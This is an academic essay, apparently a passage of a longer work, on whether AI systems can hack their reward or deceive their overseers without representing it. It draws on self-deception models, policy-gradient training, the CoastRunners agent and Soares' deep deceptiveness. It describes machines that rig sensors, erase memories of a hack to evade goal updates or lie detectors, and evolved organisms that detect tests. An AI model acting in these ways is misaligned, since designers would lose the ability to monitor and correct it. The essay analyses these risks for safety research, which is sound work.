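The bias was more than twice as large when the bonus depended on the guesses. Tested individually, 53 per cent of the students in the classification group and 73 per cent in the guessing group showed a bias that was significant at the 5 per cent level. The 30 students with the strongest bias were the most accurate at first, at 66.2 per cent, but fell to 62.8 per cent in the second round. A bonus for guesses may also make people think harder about their guesses, which might affect how the next character looks to them. This would explain some of the difference between the groups without any wish for good news.

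The students with a moderate bias became more confident after an answer that confirmed their guess. Those with the strongest bias did not, although they confirmed about three guesses in four. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec think that the strongly biased students partly knew what they were doing, since nobody can guess random characters that well. But they did not measure awareness directly, and the changes in confidence were only just significant. The strongly biased students also gave their confirming answers quickly, whereas someone sifting the evidence unfairly, as Mele's account would suggest, should probably have taken longer.

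The model can explain why anyone would keep this up without believing it. Let a be the value to a student of a correct guess, and c the value of a correct classification. She has guessed "male", but deep down she is certain that the character is female. If she calls it male, she gives up c. If she calls it female, the interpreter's credence that her guess was right falls from 0.5 to 0. She will call it male if

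λ × a × 0.5 > c, or λ > 2c/a.

If a and c are equal, she has to care about news more than twice as much as about outcomes (λ > 2). If the bonus makes a correct guess worth ten times as much as a correct classification, a λ of just over 0.2 is enough.

A student above the threshold confirms every guess. An interpreter that knows this learns nothing from her answers, so its credence stays at 0.5. This satisfies the constraint on ideal reasoners exactly, because the interpreter never acquires a false belief. But the student still gives wrong answers, and they leave her worse off. Perfect reasoning in one part of a mind can therefore prevent the false belief without preventing the behaviour.

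In an AI with this structure, the actor would choose plans and the interpreter would judge from outside whether each plan was a hack. The actor might keep calling a hack legitimate because admitting the truth would be worse, even if the interpreter gave the claim no weight. Such an AI would want the hack, and it would also represent that it was hacking, because the actor's deep belief that the plan is a hack is part of the calculation that leads to the choice.

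Mijović-Prelec and Prelec acknowledge that their equations would apply equally well to two people, one trying to deceive the other. We have other grounds for saying that a person's actor and interpreter belong to one mind. But a machine's interpreter might be a device that its designers added to score its behaviour, and if the machine misled that device, it would be deceiving its designers rather than itself.

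## Arranging in advance not to know

A machine could avoid doublethink by holding its contradictory beliefs on different days. It knows on Monday that a plan is a hack, arranges to forget this overnight, and sincerely denies it on Tuesday. This solves the static puzzle, because the machine never believes and disbelieves the same thing at once, and the dynamic puzzle, because by Tuesday it no longer knows about the arrangement that fooled it. But it doesn't explain why the machine would want to forget.

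### Erasing, editing and not looking

Suppose designers ask a machine to put a diamond in a vault. A sensor in the vault sends the machine a reward signal of 1 when it detects a diamond. The machine can look for a diamond, or it can rewire the sensor so that it always reports a diamond.

After rewiring the sensor, the machine could erase its memory of having done so. This may be easy if it starts each day by reading its notes from the day before, because it only has to leave the rewiring out of them. But erasing the memory wouldn't by itself make the machine believe it had a diamond. It knew it had none before it rewired the sensor, so it would still think so unless it then read the sensor and trusted the reading.

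The machine could also edit its world model, which is whatever it uses to predict what will happen. It might insert a false memory of finding a diamond on Monday, or delete the knowledge that anyone can rewire a sensor. An edit can produce any belief, including complete certainty. However, the machine relies on the same model for everything else it does. If it didn't know that wires can be moved, it would be bad at repairs, and the false memory has to fit with its other memories of where it was that day.

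The mildest method is to avoid evidence. The machine might find an easy way to trigger the sensor and not ask whether its designers would object. It then represents that the method might be a hack, and it could find out more. People sometimes spoil the evidence instead. *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2002) mentions experiments in which people with fragile self-confidence chose, before an intelligence test, to take a drug that would impair their performance. They could then learn nothing about their intelligence from a bad score.

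Avoiding evidence can't raise an ideal reasoner's confidence, but it can still serve some goals. Suppose a machine has made an honest attempt to get a diamond, which succeeds with probability 0.6, and hasn't yet opened the vault to check. If its utility equals its credence that it has a diamond, leaving the vault shut has an expected utility of 0.6. Opening it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0, which is also 0.6, so the machine gains nothing by not looking. If its utility is instead 1 when its credence is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, leaving the vault shut gives it 1, while opening it gives an expected 0.6. A machine that only wants to believe it probably has a diamond therefore has a reason not to look.

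An agent can also stay ignorant without wanting to be wrong. Ring and Orseau describe an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own program, in an environment that deletes the program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. After enough experience, the agent never takes that action again, so it would never find out if the environment later became harmless.

### Three machines and a diamond

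Whether a machine would hack and then forget depends on what it values. Suppose an honest attempt to get the diamond succeeds with probability 0.6. Rewiring the sensor works with probability 0.95 if the machine keeps the memory of doing it, and 0.93 if it also tries to erase that memory, because the erasure can fail. Assume for now that a machine that successfully forgets is certain it has the diamond, and that a machine that hasn't deceived itself knows whether it has one.

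| What the machine values | Honest attempt | Hack it remembers | Hack it then forgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having the diamond | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Receiving the signal | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Believing it has the diamond | 0.6 | 0 | 0.93 |

The machine that values the diamond actually tries to get one, because neither a false belief nor a false reading would give it a diamond. It is the kind of agent that judges possible futures by its present goals.

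The machine that values the signal rewires the sensor and keeps the memory. Forgetting would leave it 0.02 worse off, with no benefit. Most of the agents people worry about in discussions of wireheading also value the signal, so they have no need to deceive themselves.

Only the machine that values believing wants both the hack and the ignorance. If it remembered the hack, it would know that the vault was empty, and the hack would be worthless to it. It still represents the hack when it makes its choice. It calculates 0.93 by predicting that the sensor will be wrong and that it will later trust the sensor, and it would have no reason to plan to erase its memory if it thought the plan didn't involve a hack. So premise 2 of the doublethink objection, that an agent aware of a hack will not carry it out, is true of this machine only when it can't forget the hack.

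The later machine can also carry out a hack without representing it. Suppose the rewired sensor keeps working only if someone presses a reset button every morning. On Monday the machine writes itself a note to press the button "to keep the sensor clean". From Tuesday on, it tampers with its reward every morning while believing it is doing maintenance. The hack continues without the machine's knowledge, but only because of a plan it made on Monday, when it knew what the button did.

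### Why free information never hurts most agents

The machine that values the diamond would normally refuse ignorance of any kind, even about things unrelated to hacks. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability and chooses whatever has the highest expected utility never expects to do worse by collecting free evidence before it decides. Frank Ramsey had already made the argument in an unpublished note, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another forerunner in a 1931 article by Hosiasson.

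Suppose there are two vaults and the machine can open only one. The diamond is in the left vault with probability 0.6 and otherwise in the right. If the machine decides now, it opens the left vault and finds the diamond in 60 cases out of 100. If it first uses a free scanner that points to the correct vault 80 per cent of the time, and follows it, it finds the diamond in 80 cases. If the scanner were correct only 55 per cent of the time, following it would find the diamond in 55 cases, but the machine could ignore it and still find the diamond in 60.

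In general, let the possible results of the evidence be E₁, E₂ and so on, and let EU(A | E) be the expected utility of act A given result E. Deciding now is worth

max over A of Σ P(E) × EU(A | E),

because the agent has to choose one act for every result. Deciding after it sees the evidence is worth

Σ P(E) × max over A of EU(A | E),

because it can choose a different act for each result. The second amount is at least as large as the first, since the agent can always choose the same act whatever the result. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends the proof to evidence that leaves the agent uncertain about what it has observed, such as a glimpse in bad light.

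Similar reasoning applies to forgetting. If the machine already knows something, it expects the act it now considers best to be at least as good as whatever it would do after forgetting.

The proof needs several assumptions, and *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, an essay on decision theory, describes cases in which they fail. In one, you prefer a crime novel to a biography because you like suspense, but you could first read a plot summary that names the villain. The summary is free and informative, but it would ruin the novel, and you would end up with the biography. This case violates the assumption that learning something doesn't change how much an act is worth.

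In another case, a predictor fills two boxes according to whether she expects you to look out of the window. If she expects you to look, she puts $1 in the black box and nothing in the white one. If she doesn't, she puts $2 in the white box and nothing in the black one. You think the two predictions are equally likely, and you choose by what your acts would cause. If you don't look, you will take the white box, which you expect to be worth $1. If you look, you will become confident that she foresaw it and take the black box, which, before looking, you expect to be worth only $0.50. You therefore expect to do better by not looking, even though looking is free.

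Wheeler calls it a piece of "Bayesian lore" that such exceptions are only apparent, because the information has a hidden downside. On this view, the plot summary isn't free because you lose the suspense. This seems a sensible way to describe the machine that values believing. If it opens the vault after a forgotten hack, its credence that it has a diamond drops from 1 to 0. That loss of belief is itself a loss of utility, even if no later decision depends on what was in the vault. Good's theorem is still true, but it gives the machine no reason to look, because the machine's information is never free.

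### Forgetting bad news

An agent can also want to forget because it expects to disagree with its later self. Bénabou and Tirole model people who procrastinate, and their main explanation for why such people want confidence is that it gets them to work. They mention that people may also enjoy thinking well of themselves, and that believing in their own ability may help them convince others.

In a simplified version, a woman is thinking about writing a book. Tomorrow she will decide whether to start, which costs c in effort. The book succeeds with probability θ and then brings her V at a later date. Today both the effort and the success are in the future, and she wants to start if θ × V > c. Tomorrow the effort will be immediate, and she will count later benefits at only a fraction β of their value. She will therefore start only if

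β × θ × V > c.

Let V be 100, c be 30 and β be 0.5. Her chance of success is 0.4 if she gets bad news about her talent and 0.8 otherwise. If she gets the bad news and remembers it, the book will seem worth 0.5 × 0.4 × 100, or 20, which is less than c, so she won't start. But today she thinks even a book with a 0.4 chance of success is worth 40, which is more than c, so she has a reason to forget the news.

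Bénabou and Tirole assume that a person can change the probability of remembering something, at some cost. She can dwell on praise, throw away a letter, or spend time with people who won't bring the matter up. She can't invent good news, though, and she knows that her memory may be selective. If no bad news comes to mind tomorrow, she has to ask whether there was none or whether she suppressed it. Let q be the probability that there was no bad news, and λ the probability that she would have remembered it. The probability that there really was none is then

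r = q / (q + (1 − q) × (1 − λ)).

Suppose she always suppresses bad news (λ = 0) and q is 0.6. Then r is also 0.6, and she puts her chance of success at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64. She needs more than 0.6 to start, so the forgetting works and she starts. If q is only 0.4, she puts her chance at 0.56 and doesn't start. Her habit of forgetting now does harm, because she gives up even when there was no bad news to forget.

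In the full model, the effort a task takes also varies, so an overconfident person can take on tasks that aren't worth the effort. Someone only slightly inclined to procrastinate remembers everything, because overconfidence is the greater danger. Someone strongly inclined to procrastinate suppresses all bad news. A person in between could settle into either habit, because the more she suppresses, the less she trusts a memory with no bad news in it. That lowers her risk of overconfidence and makes it safer to suppress the next piece of bad news.

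In this model, most people can overrate themselves even though everyone reasons perfectly. Take 100 people like the woman with q at 0.4, all of whom suppress bad news. The 60 who got bad news rate their chances at 0.56 when their true chance is 0.4. The other 40 also say 0.56, but their true chance is 0.8. The overestimates and the underestimates each total 9.6, as the Bayesian constraint requires.

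So this agent knows that it chooses what to remember. When the woman suppresses the bad news, she has it in mind and suppresses it because of what it implies about her. Later she knows that she tends to suppress bad news, but not what she forgot. Charles Darwin had noticed that he forgot unfavourable facts sooner than favourable ones, so he wrote down every fact that went against his results "without fail and at once". Bénabou and Tirole also consider people who underestimate how selective their memories are, and find that most of their results still hold as long as people are not too naive. For somebody completely naive, self-deception would be easy and always beneficial.

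Some experimental evidence supports the assumption that people can suppress memories. Marginal Revolution's *The dynamics of motivated beliefs* (2020) quotes a paper by Florian Zimmermann, who gave participants feedback on an IQ test. They recalled negative feedback significantly less accurately than positive feedback. Those with bad results also seemed to suppress memories of the test itself, which makes sense if people who remember taking a test but not the result suspect the worst.

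A machine that doesn't overvalue the present wouldn't have the woman's motive, but it might have a similar one if it expected its designers to change its goals. Suppose a machine that values the signal has rewired its sensor and expects an overnight update to make it value the diamond instead. The updated machine would repair the sensor if it knew what had happened, so the present machine has a reason to erase its memory of the rewiring, even though it doesn't value false beliefs for their own sake. It too represents the hack when it plans the erasure.

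### Optimistic beliefs that nobody chose

Brunnermeier and Parker, in *Optimal Expectations* (2005), explain false beliefs by the pleasure of looking forward to things. A person who expects an investment to pay off enjoys the prospect before they know the outcome, but their optimism also leads them to invest badly. In the simplest case there are two periods, and the person consumes only in the second. Their well-being is

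W = ½ × Ê[u] + ½ × E[u].

Both terms average the utility u the person gets from what they end up with. Ê uses the probabilities they believe, so the first term is the pleasure of anticipation. E uses the true probabilities, so the second term is how well things turn out on average. The person chooses whatever looks best given their beliefs, and those beliefs are the ones that maximize W.

In this model, a little optimism nearly always leaves people better off. Suppose that each percentage point by which somebody overestimates their chances adds 0.1 units of pleasure, and that the resulting bad decisions take away 0.005 units times the square of the overestimate. With an overestimate of one point, they gain 0.1 units and lose 0.005. At ten points they gain 1 and lose 0.5, which is the largest net gain possible. At twenty points the gain and the loss are both 2. The loss is small at first because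 someone whose beliefs are nearly right makes nearly the right decision.

The model limits what people can believe. For example, they can be sure they will win a lottery only if they have a ticket. The model also implies that people are more realistic when mistakes have worse consequences, and Brunnermeier and Parker note that weather forecasters and people who publish gambling odds make very accurate predictions. This resembles Mele's suggestion that Don was more careful about his paper than about the referees because he had more to lose.

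Unlike Bénabou and Tirole's procrastinator, this person doesn't know that their beliefs are being chosen. Brunnermeier and Parker call the process "hard-wired and subconscious", and they assume that people are unaware that their beliefs may be biased. Someone who knew about the process could work backwards from their beliefs to the true probabilities. In a footnote, Brunnermeier and Parker consider a person who realises that their beliefs come from a limited set, and suggest allowing only beliefs whose errors this person couldn't detect.

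An agent like this could pursue a hack without representing that it is doing so. If it enjoyed the prospect of having a diamond, it might overestimate the chance that a shortcut was legitimate, especially when a mistake would do it little harm. But the agent hasn't arranged its own ignorance. In the model, something else sets its beliefs, using true probabilities that the agent doesn't have. The model also gives no reason to set those beliefs in order to change what the agent does, because Brunnermeier and Parker treat changed behaviour purely as a drawback of optimism. Bénabou and Tirole's procrastinator, by contrast, forgets because she wants to change what she does tomorrow.

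### What the later machine can work out

The figure of 0.93 in the diamond example depends on the machine being certain on Tuesday that it has the diamond. An intelligent machine might not be certain. If it still knows that it values believing it has the diamond, and that it could have rewired the sensor, it can repeat Monday's calculation and conclude that it probably did.

Suppose the hack is possible on half of all Mondays, and the machine always uses it when it can. Over 200 Mondays, it gets 60 diamonds from 100 honest attempts and succeeds in 93 of 100 attempts at the hack. On the Tuesday after each of these 153 successes, the sensor reports a diamond and the machine remembers nothing suspicious. Its credence that it has a diamond should be 60/153, or about 0.39. If its utility equals its credence, hacking and forgetting has an expected utility of 0.93 × 0.39, or about 0.36, instead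 of 0.93.

This suspicion doesn't stop the machine from hacking, because an honest attempt would leave it just as suspicious on Tuesday and so would be worth only 0.6 × 0.39, or about 0.24. A machine that foresaw this problem would want a record it couldn't falsify, since an honest attempt would then be worth 0.6 again, which is better than 0.36. An intelligent machine that values believing might therefore ask its designers to make hacking impossible, for much the same reason that a person might choose friends who always tell them the truth.

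The machine could get around this by also forgetting what it values, or that sensors can fail, but every extra edit makes it worse at other tasks and can leave traces, such as a gap in a log or a battery with less charge than it should have. Bénabou and Tirole consider how a person could forget something without remembering that they had tried to forget it. They suggest that many of the things people do to forget have other explanations. A man may remember that he drank a lot of wine one evening, but not whether he wanted the wine or wanted to forget something. A machine could likewise delete its logs every month to save space, so that a missing log would be weak evidence that it had tried to forget something.

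More intelligence would help the machine both hide clues on Monday and find them on Tuesday. It becomes more likely to find one as time passes, because it has to hide them all at once but can come across one on any later day. If it has a 1 per cent chance each day of discovering the truth, the probability that it still holds the false belief after n days is 0.93 × 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 0.6 on day 44. An honest attempt is better for a machine that cares about what it will believe after that, because it wouldn't have to hide anything to keep a true belief.

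A completely deceived machine also won't protect its false belief. It is certain that the diamond is there, so it has no reason to keep the vault shut. It might open the vault to sell the diamond, or call a technician if the sensor makes an odd noise. The machine has to arrange any protection while it still knows the truth, perhaps by sealing the vault on Monday or hiding the key. If part of the machine kept the secret and steered the rest away from the vault, that part would still represent the hack. The machine could also avoid all outside information, as Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker does when it blinds itself with the delusion box, but then it would be unprepared for threats.

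### Whether training would produce a machine that values believing

Evolution may have given people a stake in what they believe. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that overconfidence may benefit a species by pushing individuals to explore, forage and fight more than is good for them. Brunnermeier and Parker add that happiness is correlated with better health, and that people whose optimism shrinks when mistakes become more harmful are harder to exploit than people with a fixed bias. These arguments don't transfer well to machines. A machine gets no health benefit from happiness, and ordinary training doesn't reward it for a pleasant expectation that turns out to be false.

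If training contains no opportunities to hack, having the diamond, receiving the signal and believing it has the diamond mostly occur together, and a machine might learn to value any of them. But a machine in training often makes honest mistakes, such as taking a piece of glass for the diamond. A machine that valued the belief would stop there and get no reward. Training should therefore weaken this goal more than the other two, though how much depends on how often such mistakes occur.

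If training contains opportunities to hack, a hack the machine remembers earns the signal with probability 0.95, and a forgotten hack earns it with probability 0.93. Forgetting is slightly worse, and the machine would also have to try forgetting before training could reinforce it. So ordinary training seems unlikely to produce planned forgetting.

Two kinds of training would make an agent more likely to arrange in advance not to know that it is hacking its reward. One is Hibbard's remedy of calculating reward from the machine's beliefs. If designers rewarded the machine for believing that it had succeeded, it would get the same payoffs as the machine that values believing that it has succeeded. The designers could avoid that problem by scoring each plan with the beliefs the machine has when it makes the plan.

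In the other kind of training, the designers ask the machine after every task whether it cheated, and withhold the reward if it admits to cheating or if a reliable lie detector shows that it is lying. The machine then gets nothing for a hack it remembers but still gets 0.93 for one it has forgotten, so a machine that values only the signal has as much reason to forget as one that values believing. Bénabou and Tirole similarly suggest that believing in one's own ability makes it easier to convince others. The designers could do better by examining the machine's plans before it acts, because a machine that intends to forget a hack still has to represent it at that point.

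## How reward can be hacked with no thought of hacking

Training can establish a habit of hacking in an agent that never thought about it. An agent can also mistake a hack for a legitimate plan, or trust a part of itself that too readily reports success. Designers who inspect an agent's plans can therefore miss a hack, because they will find one there only if the agent planned it. This counts against Premise 1 of the doublethink objection, which suggests that inspecting plans is enough because an agent that doesn't know an action is a hack has no reason to take it.

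### Training strengthens whatever scored well

Policy-gradient algorithms adjust an agent's policy according to how well its actions scored. In the simplest version, an agent in situation s takes action a and receives reward r. The algorithm then changes the policy's adjustable numbers, θ, by

Δθ = α × r × ∇ log π(a | s).

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in situation s, and α is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which changing θ raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. The algorithm therefore makes a rewarded action more likely, and a larger reward produces a larger change.

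Consider a policy with only two behaviours. The honest act earns 0.7, an exploit earns 1.0, and the policy starts by using the exploit 5 per cent of the time (p = 0.05). Let θ be the log-odds of the exploit, which is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). With a learning rate of 1, each exploit raises θ by 1.0 × 0.95, or 0.95, and each honest act lowers it by 0.7 × 0.05, or 0.035. In 100 attempts at these odds, 5 exploits would add 4.75 and 95 honest acts would subtract about 3.33. The average push is about 0.014 per attempt towards the exploit. In general it is

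p × (1 − p) × (1.0 − 0.7)

per unit of learning rate.

These small pushes add up. At a learning rate of 0.1, a policy that follows the average push uses the exploit half the time after about 830 attempts and 95 per cent of the time after about 1,660. If it starts by using the exploit once in 1,000 attempts, it needs about 34,000 attempts to use it half the time. A policy that never tries the exploit never learns it, which was Turner's point about the drug on the other side of the world.

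No term in the formula represents the agent's beliefs. They may affect p by changing how often the agent tries the exploit, but whether the exploit becomes more or less likely depends only on the two rewards.

The first exploit may well be an accident, but its spread depends on the reward it earns. If the exploit earned 0.6, the average push would be about 0.005 the other way, and the policy would gradually drop it. The doublethink objection can allow for accidents, but this process reliably turns the ones that earn enough reward into habits.

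*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes an OpenAI agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people understand the aim as finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress round the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the aim. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its laps so that it hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. DeepMind (2020) cited this as a case in which the reward for hitting targets had made circling the optimal policy, so the training had worked correctly, but on a score that didn't match the aim.

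The agent could not have known that circling was a hack. Its only evidence of what OpenAI wanted was the score, and circling in the lagoon scored higher. It didn't want to cheat, and it probably didn't want the points either. If someone had stopped its training and then made the targets worthless, it would presumably have gone on circling, because a policy of this kind doesn't work out what its actions will earn. Premise 1 is right that such an agent has no reason to circle, if a reason is something the agent weighs, but it doesn't follow that the agent won't circle.

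*Reward is not the optimization target* argues that an agent selected for getting a lot of reward need not want reward, just as evolution selected animals for spreading their genes without producing animals that mainly care about that. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training selects for reaching red objects as strongly as for getting reward. In CoastRunners, training selected both for scoring points and for circling that particular lagoon, and the high score doesn't show that the agent cared about either.

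Bach's claim was about superintelligent machines, and the boat agent was far from superintelligent. But the same formula applies to a policy of any size, so training could give a far more capable system habits that do not come from its beliefs. Unlike the boat agent, that system might later notice such a habit.

### Searching past an imperfect check

A planner with no bad habits can still choose a hack by mistake. The chess program that collected wins from dropped connections went wrong because it examined attractive plans less carefully than dull ones, but careful, even-handed checking might not have prevented the hack.

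Suppose an agent considers 1,000 plans, of which 100 are hacks. It wants to avoid hacks, so it examines every plan with equal care and rejects those it recognises as hacks. It misses 2 per cent of the hacks, so two remain along with the 900 honest plans. An agent that picked at random from these would choose a hack only about 0.2 per cent of the time. But this agent picks the plan with the highest score, so it will choose a hack if the hacks score highest.

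The number of hacks the agent misses would vary from one search to the next. If it has an independent 2 per cent chance of missing each hack, at least one gets through in about 87 per cent of searches, and the agent can then adopt it.

Premise 1 is false of this agent. It has a reason to carry out the plan because it expects a high score, but it doesn't know that the plan is a hack. It wants to carry out the plan without wanting to hack its reward, just as Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta without wanting to marry his mother. Unlike in Mele's cases, the agent's wishes don't bias its judgement. It is just as likely to overlook a hack that would score poorly as one that would score well, although it then chooses only the hacks that would score well.

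The paperclip maker from the forum discussion may be an agent of this kind. It stops work because an infinite universe already holds infinitely many paperclips. If its utility is the total number of paperclips in existence, and that number is infinite, a million more would make no difference, so stopping scores as high as building a factory. This reasoning passes the machine's checks for wireheading and manipulated perceptions because it doesn't involve tampering with the reward function or the cameras.

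This may not be a hack. The machine may simply have followed its utility function to a conclusion that its designers overlooked. They could change the function to count only the paperclips the machine makes itself, but they would still have to worry about other arguments of this sort.

Evolution can also get past a check without any planner. *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* recalls a problem that the computer scientist Charles Ofria had in 2000 while studying simulated organisms. He wanted to limit how fast they replicated, so he had the simulation test each new mutant in isolation and delete any that replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment, pause there, and replicate normally once released. Making the test harder to recognise did not solve the problem. Ofria finally solved it by watching for fast replication directly and stopping it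 when it began. The organisms had information about where they were, which affected what they did, but no information that anyone objected to fast replication.

### Blocking one hack and getting its neighbour

Yudkowsky calls the general difficulty the "nearest unblocked strategy". If an AI ranks X as its best option and its designers add a penalty meant to exclude X, the next-best option may be the one most similar to X that escapes the penalty (Arbital, *Nearest unblocked strategy*).

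In the page's main example, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin, so the programmers penalize that by 100 units. The AI then considers cocaine, and after that a new drug that is not on any list. The programmers block the AI from forcibly drugging people itself, so it plans to have a separate machine administer the heroin, then to pay people to do it, and then to run an advertising campaign. Once the programmers have blocked all of these, it goes back to helping with the rubbish. Later it becomes too capable for anyone to edit against its will, and it notices that it could alter people's brains to produce their own opiates.

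An AI could get around a penalty without any thought of evading its programmers. Suppose that administering heroin produces 60 units of happiness, paying someone else to do it produces 58, and telling jokes produces 10. A penalty for administering heroin lowers the first figure to −40. The AI then switches to paying someone else because 58 is more than 10, and it does not need to consider why the penalty was added.

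However, people do much the same thing knowingly. Arbital points out that when a new law blocks a profitable scheme, the next scheme often barely stays within the letter of the law. The lawyers who design it usually know what the law was meant to prevent. A series of near neighbours is therefore evidence that something is searching, but not of what it represents.

The problem arises only when the AI is searching for whatever meets some criterion, the range of options is too complicated for its designers to list, and the designers can't specify exactly what they value. Noughts and crosses has so few options that a designer can forbid the centre square and be sure that no other square is almost the centre. Chess is complicated, but a program can identify a win exactly, so nobody has to keep patching its definition of winning. This helps to explain why Omohundro's chess program is a reassuring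 example, unlike the happiness machine.

Christiano replied that nobody is likely to build a system that maximises something subject to a list of exceptions, because the design looks "totally doomed". That is reasonable advice to designers, but an agent that follows the amended Lebowski rule imposes this design on itself, because it chooses the most rewarding plan that it doesn't perceive as a hack. It can therefore still choose a hack that its concept of a hack doesn't cover.

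Arbital recommends the opposite approach, in which people approve certain kinds of plan and the AI uses only those. The AI would then seldom come across unfamiliar hacks or unfamiliar solutions. The forum commenter who invented the paperclip example thought that banning every shortcut would sacrifice the most interesting part of an AI's creativity.

### A deceptive plan made of innocent steps

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares described a subtler problem that he called deep deceptiveness. He was writing about AIs that mislead people, but his argument also applies to hacks. In his story, an AI is designing something like a bacterium and sends lists of experiments to a laboratory. Its designers have trained it against deception, and it has developed an internal filter that shuts down any thought that leads toward deception. It can't even consider that the operators review its instructions.

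The AI notices that long instructions are followed by long delays. The delays happen because the operators read what it sends, but to the AI the delays are an unexplained obstacle. It works out that the delays also depend on how novel the instructions are and seem to have something to do with the operators, and then the filter stops it.

Another part of the AI, which deals with stalled work, detects only that some thinking has halted. It uses a technique that has worked elsewhere, translating the problem into an abstract network of points and connections. Some of the points stand for operators, and some of the connections carry numbers for how carefully those operators check. It searches the network and finds an answer, which is to send a dozen smaller requests first and then the long one on a particular weekday. The filter doesn't react, because it has never needed to cover networks. Extending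 it to them might make the AI worse at strategy games and at routing traffic through computer networks.

Each step in this story is an ordinary way of solving problems. Soares argues that deceiving the operators would in fact serve the AI's goals, and that a general problem solver is built to find and use such facts. Training can teach the AI to avoid certain thoughts, but it could still discover this fact by another route. Soares calls the story implausible and overly specific, and it is an illustration rather than evidence about any real system.

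It is hard to say whether this AI represents the deception. The network contains the facts that make the plan deceptive, and an engineer who understood the network could identify the deception from them. Those facts also determine which plan the AI chooses. But the AI can't use them to recognise the plan as deceptive, so it couldn't refuse the plan for that reason even if it were trying to avoid deception. On balance, it doesn't represent the deception, though it comes much closer than the boat agent came to representing a hack.

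One commenter suggested giving the AI an aversion to deceptive plans instead of a filter that deletes thoughts. The aversion could extend to plans such as looking for something that works like deception but doesn't count as it. This AI would not look for a way around its own safeguard, but it might still stumble on one, like the planner with 1,000 plans. The commenter hoped that early and careful training would make this rare.

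### Parts that report their own success

An AI can also plan soundly from false information. The forum commenter who compared an AI's subsystems to the departments of a bureaucracy wrote that if the subsystems exaggerated their success, the AI would in effect be hacking its own reward, though not formally.

An agent can hack its reward even if no part of it represents the hack or wants it. Suppose a cleaning robot gets a reward of 1 whenever its vision module reports a clean floor, and the same reward trains the module. If the floor is clean 60 per cent of the time, an accurate module earns 0.6 on average, while a module that always reports a clean floor earns 1.0. Training pushes the module towards false reports for the same reason that it pushed the boat into the lagoon. The robot's planner treats the report as true and sends the robot to recharge. The module is too simple to represent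 a hack, and the planner doesn't represent one because it relies on the module's false report.

In *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021), Byrnes illustrates the danger of training perception this way by imagining a human brain redesigned so that any bad experience changes every connection that contributed to it. Ned, who has this brain, is camping in the outback when he wakes to a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running towards him. Afterwards he is less keen on camping there, which is what the designer wanted. But he is also less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and his visual system is less likely to classify a moving black shape as a spider. Astral Codex Ten's *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning* similarly argues that being mauled by a lion should make you less inclined to plan a visit to Lion Country, but not less able to see a lion.

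According to Byrnes, real brains mostly avoid this because reward doesn't train all of their parts. Low-level perception seems to learn by predicting the next sensory input. The brainstem and hypothalamus, which calculate the reward signal, seem not to learn at all. If they learned to maximise the signal they calculate, they would end up like the robot's vision module.

Byrnes would separate the parts of an AI in the same way. In an AI trying to invent a better solar panel, he would give the part that chooses what to tell the designers its own reward for clear and honest communication. If the whole AI had a single reward for progress on the panel, that part might choose words that manipulate the designers into helping. He acknowledges that parts with separate rewards may try to trick or hack one another.

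Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, treat this as one of several obstacles to understanding agents that are part of the world they act in. The version published online by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describes an agent with two subsystems. One aims only for accurate beliefs, and the other uses those beliefs to track how well it is doing. If the second becomes much more capable than the first, it may decide to fool the first. They ask how a system can tell one of its parts to do X, rather than to convince the rest of the system that it is doing X, without giving that part the system's entire set of goals.

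Demski and Garrabrant grant that treating subsystems as separate agents with goals isn't very realistic, but goals might appear in parts that nobody designed. Training searches a very large range of possible policies and could settle on one with a component that does its own planning, towards an aim that merely correlated with good scores. They compare such components to people, who evolved through selection for reproduction but want many other things.

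If one component of a system deliberately fools the rest, that component represents the hack. The system as a whole may not, if its main planner acts only on what the component reports. This resembles Davidson's divided mind, except that the informed component has its own motive and draws the planner towards the hack by making the hack look like success.

### How desire steers thought

Even when perception is separated from reward, desire can still influence belief in one way, through people's choice of where to look. Byrnes (2023), in *Valence & Beliefs*, observes that people don't spend all day opening their wallets expecting to find them full of cash. Seeing an empty wallet corrects their beliefs whether they like it or not. But someone who wants to believe that socialists are violent can search for news about violent socialists and read the first fifty stories. Their brain then learns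 from those stories in the normal way, and they come to believe it sincerely.

Byrnes explains these choices by valence, which he defines in the essay *Valence* as a brain signal that determines whether a thought is kept. A thought with positive valence stays and may lead to action, but if the valence is negative, the brain discards the thought and looks for another.

Someone who wants to open a coconut keeps the open coconut in mind and looks for steps that would lead there. The idea is attractive, so the search feels worthwhile and they continue. Someone looking for flaws in their own design has to keep its failure in mind. That idea is unpleasant, so they tend to stop early, for weak reasons. Organisations sometimes give this job to a separate "red team", whose members want the plan to fail and so enjoy looking for ways it could.

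This could produce the bias that Mele describes in Don, who stopped too soon when he read the referees' comments. It also makes a search for plans more dangerous. In the example with 1,000 plans, if the agent misses 2 per cent of the ten highest-scoring hacks, the chance that at least one gets through is about 18 per cent. If it wants those ten so much that it misses 20 per cent of them, the chance rises to about 89 per cent.

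An agent like this overlooks the problem partly because the plan appeals to it, so it comes closer to wanting the hack than the unbiased planner does. It may also slightly suspect a problem. According to Byrnes, people learn from experience that engaging seriously with a good argument against a belief tends to make them doubt it, so they avoid the argument from the start if doubt would be unwelcome. They represent that considering the argument might be unpleasant, but not what they would find.

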